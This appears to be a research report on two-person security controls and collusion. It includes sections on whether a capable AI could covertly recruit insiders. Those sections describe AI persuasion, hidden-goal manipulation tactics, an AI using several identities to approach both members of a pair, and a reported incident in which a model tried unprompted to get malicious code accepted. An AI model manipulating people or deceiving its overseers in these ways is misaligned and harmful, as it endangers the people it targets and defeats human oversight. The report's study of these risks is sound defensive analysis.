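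Two-person control would be easier to test. Inspectors could plant errors in training equipment without warning and compare how many a lone technician finds with how many a pair finds. If pairs found fewer, the second person would be doing harm. If pairs found more, but fewer than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, the second person would be helping less than managers think. Airlines could also be compared, because since 2016 some have kept the rule that two people must always be in the cockpit and others have not. That could show whether the rule helps when a pilot falls ill, but deliberate crashes are too rare to compare.

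Planted errors measure attention, but a technician who spots one may still take money to keep quiet. Security staff could test for this by staging bribes and comparing how often people report an offer when they think they are the only target with how often they report it when they think a colleague has received the same offer. If people report less often in the second case, shirking lowers the reporting rate on which the defenders' case depends.

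## The case that a capable AI is a new kind of recruiter, and the doubts

Sagan and the defenders of two-person control were thinking of human recruiters, who can court only a few people at a time and may go to prison if one of them talks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that AI could remove the limit on numbers. People who want to run scams or put pressure on chosen individuals have always needed human workers to talk to their targets, and a capable AI could do this instead.

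The argument is that an AI could talk to hundreds of employees at a missile base or power station at once and tailor each conversation to the person. It could wait months before asking for anything improper. It could approach both members of a two-person team under different names, so that each thinks they are talking to a different person. If one of them reported it, the police would have nobody to arrest, and the AI could start again under a new name.

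Only some of this rests on evidence. Experiments have shown that AI systems can hold thousands of conversations and change opinions by text more than expert humans do. Researchers have not tested whether an AI can cultivate someone for months, slowly building trust or dependence before making an improper request. They also have not tested whether it could win over two colleagues who check each other's work, or get a trained employee to break a serious rule.

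### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, participants in online surveys rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the change in ratings against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

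The best human persuaders in each group except the random survey workers could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four were world champions, and they helped choose the topics. The AI systems still beat every human group, moving opinions by about 14 points on average.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
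|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their results then improved by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by about four points. The systems in these experiments included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

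The AI's lead depended on how much it wrote and how fast, which matters more for a covert recruiter than the size of the lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

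An AI that poses as a consultant or an old friend has to type like one. On this evidence, it would argue about as well as a coached debating champion, but no better. Unlike a human recruiter, though, whoever runs the AI could use it on every employee at the same time. This matters more in an industry with a large workforce than at a missile base, where few people hold the right posts and a human recruiter could approach most of them.

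Tailoring messages to their readers may add less persuasive power than proponents of this argument assume. One team found in 2024 that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones, but Hackenburg and others found only small gains in large experiments the following year.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, usually ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A recruiter who needs someone to act on a particular night would have to keep talking to that person until then. An AI could do that cheaply, but nobody has measured whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

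### From opinions to actions

People can change their minds about a policy without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to a persuasive AI, to one of 18 canvassers, or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the persuasive AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

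Part of that lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. A recruiter would care more about that difference, because he needs someone to agree. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of actions with 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In the second of two studies, talking with a persuasive AI for about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The researchers did not compare the AI with human persuaders,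 and measured signatures straight after the conversation.

They also found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Of eight persuasion strategies, the fact-heavy approach that works best on opinions raised signatures the least, though still by 16.2 points. The AI's victory over the debaters is therefore a poor guide to how well it could get people to do things.

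Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same is true of insiders, an AI would do best with employees who already resent their employer or sympathise with a hostile cause, the kind of people PRP officials try to find and remove. This also suggests that thousands of simultaneous conversations would be better used to search a workforce for the few such employees.

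Other experiments found weaker effects on behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the model, which had a hidden goal such as steering them towards a riskier investment. Others read cards that argued for one side. The researchers then asked for a commitment in principle and a small sum of money on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health).

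The model clearly beat the cards on only two of these six requests, signing a petition and investing a bonus of about a dollar. The investment was hardly a sacrifice, since people who made it hoped to profit. In health, the model did not clearly change behaviour at all. The researchers suspect that its safety training made it dull and repetitive on medical subjects, and that the health cards happened to be convincing. Participants in India often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States, which is a reason for caution about applying these results to a missile crew.

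A chat window does not seem to be persuasive in itself, either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that people chose sponsored products 22.4 percent of the time when ordinary search results listed them first, and 26.8 percent of the time when a chatbot listed them first without promoting them. The difference could be due to chance.

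### Costly and forbidden acts

A recruiter of insiders has to ask for much more than a signature or a few pence. The best evidence on larger requests comes from debt collection, where AI did worse than humans. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. For the first five days, AI made the calls for half of a random sample of overdue debts, and humans made them for the other half. By the fifth day, the AI had recovered less than the humans, and the difference was equal to 12 percent of the original late payments.

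Humans took over all the cases on the sixth day and closed most of the gap within weeks, but about 0.8 points of it remained almost a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve monthly payments. Small debts stayed with the AI permanently, and its shortfall on those was still around 5 points after a year.

The AI was much worse at getting borrowers to promise to pay. On the first call that a borrower answered, the share who promised was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. A recruiter likewise needs accomplices who agree and then follow through.

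These callers date from around 2021, and today's systems are far more capable. But one of Choi and colleagues' explanations, that people may feel less bound by a promise to a machine, may still apply. That can only happen if people know they are talking to a machine. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but their success rate fell by 80 percent when they disclosed at the start of the call that they were AI. So an AI recruiter has a strong reason to pass as human, even though it would then have to give up its advantage in speed.

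There is even less evidence on forbidden acts. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave people advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, some of it written by humans and some by an early language model. Dishonest advice from either source led people to cheat more, while honest advice did not make them more honest. Cheating in an experiment is far less serious than sabotage, which can lead to prison. Still, the result gives no reason to think that people follow dishonest advice only when it comes from another person.

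An AI might also make a forbidden act seem less wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that five-minute conversations changed people's judgments of how immoral certain acts were, and that the change was still there two weeks later. The petition results are a reason not to assume that people who judge an act less harshly are more likely to commit it.

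### Patience, separate identities and arrest

The closest thing to a test of patience is an experiment with five consecutive conversations. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss some of them with an adviser. Some AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the reliable one 38 percent.

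People relied heavily on the AI from the start and became wary only after seeing it make mistakes. In a separate comparison, people followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. These results suggest a different danger from the stranger with a long-term plan. An AI that employees openly use at work needs no disguise, can write at any speed, and may already have their trust.

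That trust is more dangerous when people can't check what the AI tells them. A launch crew checks an order against a sealed code, whoever sent it. But a technician who asks an AI assistant whether to cap a cable may not learn until much later that the answer was wrong. If he follows a wrong answer, he becomes an insider without knowing it, and his partner is the remaining safeguard.

Few studies have tested the use of several identities. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants rated an AI persuader as more convincing when a second AI agent gave in to its arguments than when the second agent held out. But neither condition differed significantly from the control, so adding an agent that gave in brought no clear benefit.

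An AI that approached both members of a real pair would also run a risk that this experiment left out. Two officers who share a shift underground have hours to talk, and they might discover that both had recently met a generous stranger online. Each extra identity the AI used would increase its chance of being caught.

An AI recruiter can't be arrested, but human fraudsters who run romance scams from abroad already have much of the same protection. If a person is directing the AI, the police can look for that person, and an AI company that notices the conversations can close the account. The bigger difference is that an AI might be able to continue after being reported. At the 30 percent reporting rate in the defenders' worked example, a recruiter who is stopped by the first report has about a 2 percent chance of winning two recruits, while an AI that could continue under new names after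 two reports would have about a 10 percent chance. That would work only if security staff received a report and then failed to warn the rest of the unit.

None of these experiments measured how often people would report an approach, which is what the defenders' case depends on most. The closest evidence comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers, in which participants also rated whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their ratings had almost no relationship to the share of false claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05), which is discouraging because people are unlikely to report deception they don't notice.

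### Would a model try, and would trained staff give in?

A very persuasive AI poses this risk only if it tries to manipulate people. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, expect leading models to have an extremely low tendency to do so by default. Google DeepMind's results are less reassuring. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in conversations about public policy. The tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when its instructions called for them, and still appeared in 8.8 percent when it had a hidden goal, no instruction to manipulate, and orders not to deceive.

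More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. The two sets of instructions often produced similar changes in belief and behaviour, and people were less likely to be persuaded in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. A model that avoids crude pressure may therefore be at least as dangerous as one that uses it.

A model's inclinations also offer little protection if a person orders it to deceive. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which people asked either a language model or another person to cheat for them, for instance by under-reporting income in a tax game. The language models complied more often than the people did, so someone planning a crime may find a model less likely to refuse than a human accomplice.

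Models have occasionally tried to manipulate people without such an order. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the narrow escape to human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. It also notes that the testers had given the model open internet access and switched off some safeguards.

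The people in the persuasion experiments were also probably easier targets than nuclear staff. They were online volunteers or students, with no secrets to protect, no duty to report and little to lose. Nuclear staff know that somebody might try to recruit them, which may help them resist, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when it discloses that it is trying to. Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors cite research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not have this effect. Knowing the motive therefore seems to make people warier than knowing that a machine wrote the message, but a covert recruiter would hide both.

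Knowing the subject also helps, but only somewhat. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. In their experiments with reliable and unreliable advisers, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments worked better than false ones only when people were already very confident of their own answer. A technician who knows a procedure by heart should be harder to mislead than one who is unsure, which is another reason to require the second person to understand the work.

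With so little direct evidence, Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to estimate how much a scheming AI would raise the chance of a harmful decision inside an AI company, compared with an AI that was not scheming. All eight had worked on loss of control over AI or a related field such as cybersecurity, but only some had studied persuasion. Their answers averaged roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, but for a single case they ranged from under 5 to over 30, the lowest and highest options on the form.

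Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions. The respondent with the lowest estimate for that case expected automated monitors to catch the problem anyway, while one of the respondents with the highest estimate thought people would trust an assistant that had been reliable before. Several respondents doubted that an AI could keep a scheme going for weeks or months across separate conversations. This is also one of the least tested steps in the argument about recruiters.

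The average deserves little weight. It comes from only eight people. The researchers recruited nine and dropped one, and six of the nine had also commented on drafts of the paper. The background material for respondents included the experiment in which AI beat expert debaters, so their estimates are partly a reaction to that result and do not independently confirm it.

### The trial that would settle it

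A decisive trial would have AI and human recruiters make the same request of the same kind of people. Staff in certified posts would agree in advance that they might be tested without notice during the following year. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to an AI recruiter, an experienced human recruiter or innocent contact from a stranger. After several months, the recruiter would ask for something harmless that the participant believes is forbidden, such as signing a record that says training equipment was checked when it was not.

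The researchers would record who agreed, who went through with it and who told security. They would also count how often people reported the innocent contacts, to measure false alarms. Half of the participants would take a course on recruitment tactics beforehand, to test whether training helps. In some teams the recruiter would approach both partners, so the researchers could see how often the second gives in when the first has.

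If 5 percent of people accepted a human's offer and 10 percent accepted an AI's, the researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To detect a fall in reporting from 30 to 20 percent, they would need just under 300 in each. These numbers are manageable, but many single units couldn't supply that many people, so several military services or power companies might have to take part together.

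Commanders would have to promise not to punish anyone who failed, or few people would volunteer. Staff who know they may be tested will be more careful than usual, so the trial would probably make them look more resistant than they are. That would affect the AI and the human recruiters alike, so the comparison between them would still be useful.

The reporting figures would matter most, because the defenders' case can hold even if an AI recruiter is more persuasive, but it is much weaker if people rarely report one.

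## Whether two people fail independently

The proposed trial would also test the assumption, used in most estimates of the benefit of two-person control, that the first person's choice does not affect the second's. Multiplying the two people's failure rates gives the correct probability that both fail only if the failures are independent, meaning that knowing whether one person failed gives no information about whether the other did.

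### What correlation does to the odds

Correlation, written here as c, measures how closely two events go together. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always happen together. If each person fails with probability p, both fail with probability:

p² + c·p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both people fail by coincidence, and the second is the extra risk from correlation between their failures. With p = 0.01 and no correlation, both fail 1 time in 10,000. With c = 0.1, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 is weak, and a commander would probably never notice it, but it raises the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed from 1 percent to about 11 percent.

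The table gives the number of joint failures per million pairs.

| Each person fails | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10,000 | 10,900 | 19,000 | 37,000 |
| 1% of the time | 100 | 199 | 1,090 | 3,070 |
| 0.1% of the time | 1 | 11 | 101 | 301 |

Correlation matters most when people are reliable. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles joint failures among people who fail 10 percent of the time, but multiplies them by about 100 among people who fail 0.1 percent of the time. This is a problem for the PRP, which exists to make individual failure rare. Screening that cut each person's failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would make joint failure 100 times rarer if people failed independently, but only about eleven times rarer at a correlation of 0.1.

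Two people's failures can be correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose that each person fails 0.5 percent of the time in 19 units out of 20, and 10 percent of the time in the twentieth, which is badly run. The average is just under 1 percent, so headquarters, if it knew only the average, would expect both members of a pair to fail together about once in 10,000 times. Pairs drawn from the same unit would actually fail together about 5 times in 10,000, and nearly all of those failures would be in the badly run unit.

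The same arithmetic applies to recruiters. If most approaches fail with nearly everyone and a few often work, two partners who hear the same approach will tend to give the same answer, whether or not they discuss it. An AI that tried to recruit both under different names would still use the same skills on each, so their answers would still tend to match.

Influence between partners raises the risk further. In the defenders' worked example, the recruiter has a 2 percent chance of recruiting two people. If the first recruit's encouragement raised the second person's chance of accepting from 5 to 25 percent, the recruiter's chance of getting both would rise to about 6 percent. If loyalty to a friend also cut the chance of reporting from 30 to 10 percent, the recruiter's chance would be about 10 percent.

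### Agreement for gain

Two people can fail together because they agree to, because someone threatens both, because one trusts the other to have checked, or because everyone at the site breaks the same rule. Only an agreement between them is collusion in the ordinary sense, and nuclear security experts tend to discount it. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable nuclear material. Most thought a single insider was a highly credible threat, but none thought this of several insiders working together, and only a few considered that even somewhat credible.

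Conspiracies made up about 10 percent, or roughly six, of the insider crimes in the database that Hoffman and colleagues compiled. In 1998 a group of insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb, from one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities.

Ten percent is far more than independence would predict. If people worked in random pairs and each had an independent 1 percent chance of turning criminal, pairs with one criminal would outnumber pairs with two by 198 to 1. In the database the ratio is about nine to one, which would require a correlation of about 0.17 between partners. This figure is very rough because it rests on six cases and treats every crime as if it had happened in a team of two.

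Conspirators are even more common in ordinary fraud. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which collaborators carried out 51.4 percent of internal frauds. Two-person control may itself be part of the reason, since a dishonest cashier at a bank that requires two approvals has to find a partner or give up. Fraudsters also choose their partners, while a missile officer normally works with whoever is on the schedule. These cases may not be typical either, because they are only the ones that were discovered. The figures show that people who need an accomplice often find one, but they don't measure how often people look for one and fail.

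### Coercion of both people

The vault combination at the Brink's-Mat warehouse was split between two guards, which would have stopped one dishonest guard from opening the vault alone. But both guards were in the building when six armed men arrived on the morning of November 26, 1983, and the same threat worked on both. Pedersen adds that the robbers' inside man pretended to be a victim during the raid. The inside man needed to know which guards held the combination, but he did not have to corrupt either of them.

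On the night of December 19, 2004, the Northern Bank robbers had to go to two separate homes to threaten the families of two bank officials. They dressed as police officers for at least one of the visits. Both officials had keys to the vault, and one supervised the other. The robbers took £26.5 million the next day.

Prosecutors later charged the more junior man as a willing participant and alleged that his family's kidnapping was a sham. He denied it, and a court acquitted him in 2008. A coerced employee and a willing one do the same things at a vault, so it can be hard to tell them apart even afterwards.

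In both robberies one gang planned for both people, so the correlation between their failures was close to 1. Screening for honesty and stability could not have lowered it. Bunn and Sagan cite a 1980 RAND study of major crimes, which concluded that such coercion often succeeds.

### Misplaced trust and shared habits

A second person adds no protection if they assume the first has dealt with a problem. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army major, shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, counterterrorism officials in San Diego had found his emails to a suspected terrorist and wanted an investigation, but the Washington office had jurisdiction. According to Bunn and Sagan, each office thought the other was monitoring his later messages, but neither was. If only one office had been involved, it might have kept monitoring them.

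A shared habit can disable many more people at once. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores weapons-grade uranium, tested its guards with mock attacks. In January 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general found that the guards' employer had been cheating on these tests for years. Managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers to expect. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors in their laser-tag equipment so they could not be scored as shot. The company had received top marks and $2.2 million in bonuses.

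Nobody had to recruit these guards one by one, because the cheating helped the company's income and possibly the guards' own bonuses, and a newcomer would have learned it as normal practice. Adding a second guard, or several more, from the same workforce would have done little to prevent it.

Bad equipment can also create a shared habit. In 2012 three protesters cut through Y-12's fences and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. The guards had apparently tired of responding. People inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work. This is a human example of Sagan's common-mode failure, because several people, none of them disloyal, ignored the same warning for much the same reason.

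At a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff switched off one of two radiation detectors every Thursday because fumes from the building next door kept triggering it. Everyone who worked there knew that Thursday was the best day to steal something.

### Pairs who lie together

These cases show how joint failures happen, but not how common they are, because nobody counts the pairs who refused. Experiments can count both.

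The most widely used experiment of this kind is a dice game from Weisel and Shalvi (2015), *The collaborative roots of corruption*. Two players each rolled a die that nobody else could see. The first typed in a number, and the second saw that number before rolling and typing in their own. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros; otherwise neither earned anything. The pairs were students in Germany and played 20 rounds, one of which counted for payment.

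Honest pairs would report a match about 17 percent of the time, but the 20 pairs in the main version reported one 81.5 percent of the time. A separate group of 36 people, who each played both roles, reported a match 55 percent of the time, so working with a partner made people less honest.

Partners also followed each other's example. In five pairs the first player reported a six in every round, and all five partners then claimed a match in every round. Among the other 15 pairs, only five partners did that. When the second player received a flat €1, and so gained nothing by lying, matches fell to about 42 percent. That is still far more than honest reporting would produce, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit.

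Later studies mostly support the result, though they found less lying. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, pooled experiments on groups who could lie for profit, with 10,923 participants. In the 32 versions of the dice game that paid both partners equally, pairs claimed a match 52 percent of the time. When the first player always reported a six, 68 percent of second players claimed a match every time, compared with 26 percent of other second players.

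Those last two figures imply a correlation of about 0.34 between partners. Some of it may come from pooling experiments that differed in other ways, but Leib and colleagues still found a clear link after allowing for such differences. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, criticized an earlier review of people acting alone, arguing that dishonesty experiments are often too different to average. That is a reason to distrust the overall averages in the newer review too, but it applies less to the link between partners, which comes from a single game.

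Similarities between partners seem to matter in some cases but not in others. Leib and colleagues describe an experiment that first sorted people into rule followers and rule breakers. On a scale from 0 (honest) to 100 (the most profitable lie possible), pairs of rule followers scored 16 and pairs of rule breakers scored 41. This suggests that screening helps pairs as well as individuals, but doesn't make them fully honest.

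Jankowski, Erlbruch and Tepe (2025), in *Partisan Homogeneity Does Not Increase Collaborative Corruption*, had 597 pairs of American voters play the dice game online. The pairs claimed a match 41 percent of the time, and those from the same political party lied no more than mixed pairs. The study could have missed a small effect, and belonging to the same party as a stranger is a much weaker bond than working a shift with a colleague. Du, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, came closer to a real workplace by seating partners face to face, and found that collaboration increased dishonesty there too.

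The dice game makes collusion unusually easy because neither partner can cheat the other. Andrighetto and colleagues used a game in which players could work together to cheat the experimenter but could also double-cross each other. Players kept cheating together when they could see the past reports of everyone in their group of six. With less information, they betrayed each other and collaborated poorly. People who had lied more when playing alone were also less trustworthy accomplices.

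Two-person control depends on collusion being difficult, so it should work better with strangers than with long-standing colleagues, who know a great deal about each other's honesty. A recruiter who dealt with two technicians separately could also remove their need to trust each other, though each would still have to trust the recruiter.

### Whether two officials are harder to bribe

Many governments and companies require two people to approve important decisions, partly to prevent bribery, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants, who played either officials or people who might bribe them.

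The briber could send money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted it could then return a favour that cost the official 4 units and was worth 16 to the briber. The favour also took 24 units from outsiders (other participants or, in some sessions, a donation to Doctors Without Borders). The same people played together for ten rounds.

In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two had to agree. If the two disagreed, they voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still couldn't agree, the honest choice stood. Each official could therefore veto a dishonest choice, much as each member of a launch crew can veto a launch.

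With one official, 25 percent of possible corrupt deals succeeded. If two officials had each been as willing as one and had decided independently, about 6 percent would have succeeded. Instead, 47 percent succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42 percent when they had to split it.

Correlation alone can't explain this, because if each official were willing only 25 percent of the time, both could never be willing more than 25 percent of the time, however closely their choices matched. Deciding together must have made the officials more willing. The average bribe was slightly higher with two officials, but when each received the full amount, the difference could have been due to chance. Schikora concluded from the officials' messages that arguments about profit crowded out concern for outsiders, and that discussion helped the officials see that returning favours would keep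 the bribes coming.

Other bribery experiments have had mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that groups made more corrupt decisions than individuals in both China and Germany, whether offering or taking bribes, except among German women. A student paper by Horten, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, compares three experiments. Two found more corruption under the principle, and one found less.

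The experiment that found less bribery required two people on the briber's side to agree. Adding the second person made no difference when the players met only once, but it reduced bribes when they met repeatedly. This is somewhat encouraging for a company that wants to stop its own staff from paying bribes, but it provides little evidence about whether two people at a critical post would be harder to bribe than one.

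### From a few euros to a critical post

Lying in these games usually cost only the experimenter money, and Leib and colleagues included only tasks without detection or punishment. Even so, they found less lying when it hurt other participants or a charity. On their scale from 0 to 100, groups scored 47 in the laboratory and 13 in the field. Sabotage that could kill people and lead to prison should put off far more people than a false dice report does.

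Money could have the opposite effect. Doubling the payoffs made no difference when Weisel and Shalvi repeated their experiment in Britain. But in games where partners took turns, Leib and colleagues found that lying rose by about 1.3 points for each extra dollar the group could earn. The largest sums in their review were about $50, so neither result helps much to predict how two people would respond to an offer worth several years' pay.

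In Schikora's laboratory experiment, honest officials could block a corrupt deal but could not report their partner. PRP members must do so, so a corrupt officer who sounds out a colleague risks being removed or arrested. This could make real pairs much harder to corrupt than laboratory pairs, if colleagues do report.

The effect of shared rewards probably carries over better. Pairs lied most when both profited equally, and the Y-12 guards cheated when good scores could benefit everyone involved. A launch officer on a fixed salary ordinarily gains nothing from a partner's misconduct, but would gain if a recruiter paid them both or a commander rewarded the whole crew for a perfect inspection.

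On this evidence, people in pairs are often more willing to break a rule than people alone, at least when the harm is small and nobody is checking. A second person can still make a post safer. If each person fails 1 percent of the time and the correlation between their failures is 0.1, both fail together about nine times less often than one person fails alone. At the dice game's correlation of 0.34, they do so about three times less often. Both reductions are useful, but much smaller than the hundredfold reduction that independence would give.

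How strongly two partners' failures are correlated depends on the threat. A breakdown rarely strikes both at once, so the second person adds nearly as much protection as multiplying their individual failure probabilities suggests. The second person adds almost no protection if kidnappers hold both partners' families. The protection falls somewhere between these extremes when one recruiter works on both partners or one false order reaches both, but no experiment has measured it.

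## Rotation, random pairing, duress signals and other defences against collusion

No single safeguard deals with all four causes of joint failure: agreement, coercion, misplaced trust and shared bad habits. Casinos, banks, drug manufacturers and customs offices have tried several, and most solve one problem but create another.

### Partners from separate departments

*Preventing Insider Theft* (Bunn and Glynn, 2013) draws on interviews with security managers at several US casinos and at sites that make or distribute a narcotic with a high street value. The casino managers assume that dealers, cashiers and waitresses may well steal. A cashier and a security employee must both agree before anyone enters the vault. A security officer escorts cash between the vault and the cashiers' cages, and both the person handing it over and the person receiving it sign for the amount. In the count room,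 the two-person team is typically a trained cashier and a member of the Gaming Commission, the public regulator.

At the drug plants, two people must open the vault together. They weigh the active ingredient when it leaves and again at the production line. Quality inspectors then test pills from every lot. If pills are too weak and the inspectors can't explain why, security staff investigate a possible theft. Another team checks compliance and reports to corporate headquarters, not to the site manager. Two workers who agreed to falsify the weights would still face checks by people they don't work with.

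Bunn and Glynn recommend that nuclear sites make wider use of pairs from different departments. People who answer to different managers and seldom meet are less likely to build the trust that collusion needs, or to share a grievance or a bad habit. The Y-12 guards who cheated on their tests, for example, all worked for one company.

Separation makes collusion harder but doesn't prevent it. *When the Chips Are Down* (ASIS International, 2009) describes three slot-machine technicians at one Las Vegas casino who generated false jackpots and stole an estimated $1 million or more. They shared a trade, which fits the theory, but one of the managers Bunn and Glynn cite had caught a cocktail waitress and a dealer stealing chips together. The interviews covered only a few sites and produced no figures on how much theft separation prevents.

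The main drawback is that a partner from another department may not understand the work. This matters little in a count room, where a cashier and a regulator can both count money, but a great deal when a technician is repairing a missile. A site can avoid the problem by having people from separate departments unlock the area, which takes no technical knowledge, and pairing people of the same trade for the work inside. In 1995, Bunn saw two locks on the warhead bunkers at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas. Operations staff held the key to one and security staff held the key to the other.

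### Rotation

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of officials in posts exposed to corruption. Abbink tested the idea at the University of Bonn, mostly with students, in *Staff Rotation* (1999), later published in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer an official a bribe of up to 9 talers, the laboratory's currency. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose everything they had earned. In one version the same 18 pairs played throughout, while in the other 54 people received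 new partners at random every round.

| | Fixed pairs | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Corrupt decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Officials who were offered a bribe were also less likely to return the favour when partners changed. The results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same software, so Abbink did not assign people to the two versions at random.

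Later experiments found that rotation reduced corruption among officials but had mixed effects on bribe offers. Špalek (2020), in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, found that rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when dealing with strangers, and that German firms offered bribes to strangers less often.

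All these experiments separated an official from a briber, not from a colleague. They suggest that rotation works by ending a relationship with an outsider, since a firm loses touch with an official who moves to another office. Rotation would lose most of this benefit against someone who recruits online, because the recruiter can stay in contact with an employee who changes posts.

Rotation also brings in a replacement who may discover what the last person was hiding. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own organisations. Where the employer used job rotation or compulsory holidays, the median loss was $65,000 and the fraud lasted 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months elsewhere. This does not show that rotation caused the difference, because large organisations use it four times as often as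 small ones and are also more likely to have each of the other controls.

Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to sabotage. An embezzler has to keep altering the books, and ACFE lists refusal to take holidays as a warning sign. A saboteur may need only one shift and leave nothing for a replacement to find before the attack. According to Abbink, rotation also requires staff to keep learning new jobs and to have broader skills, which tends to raise salaries.

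### Drawing pairs at random

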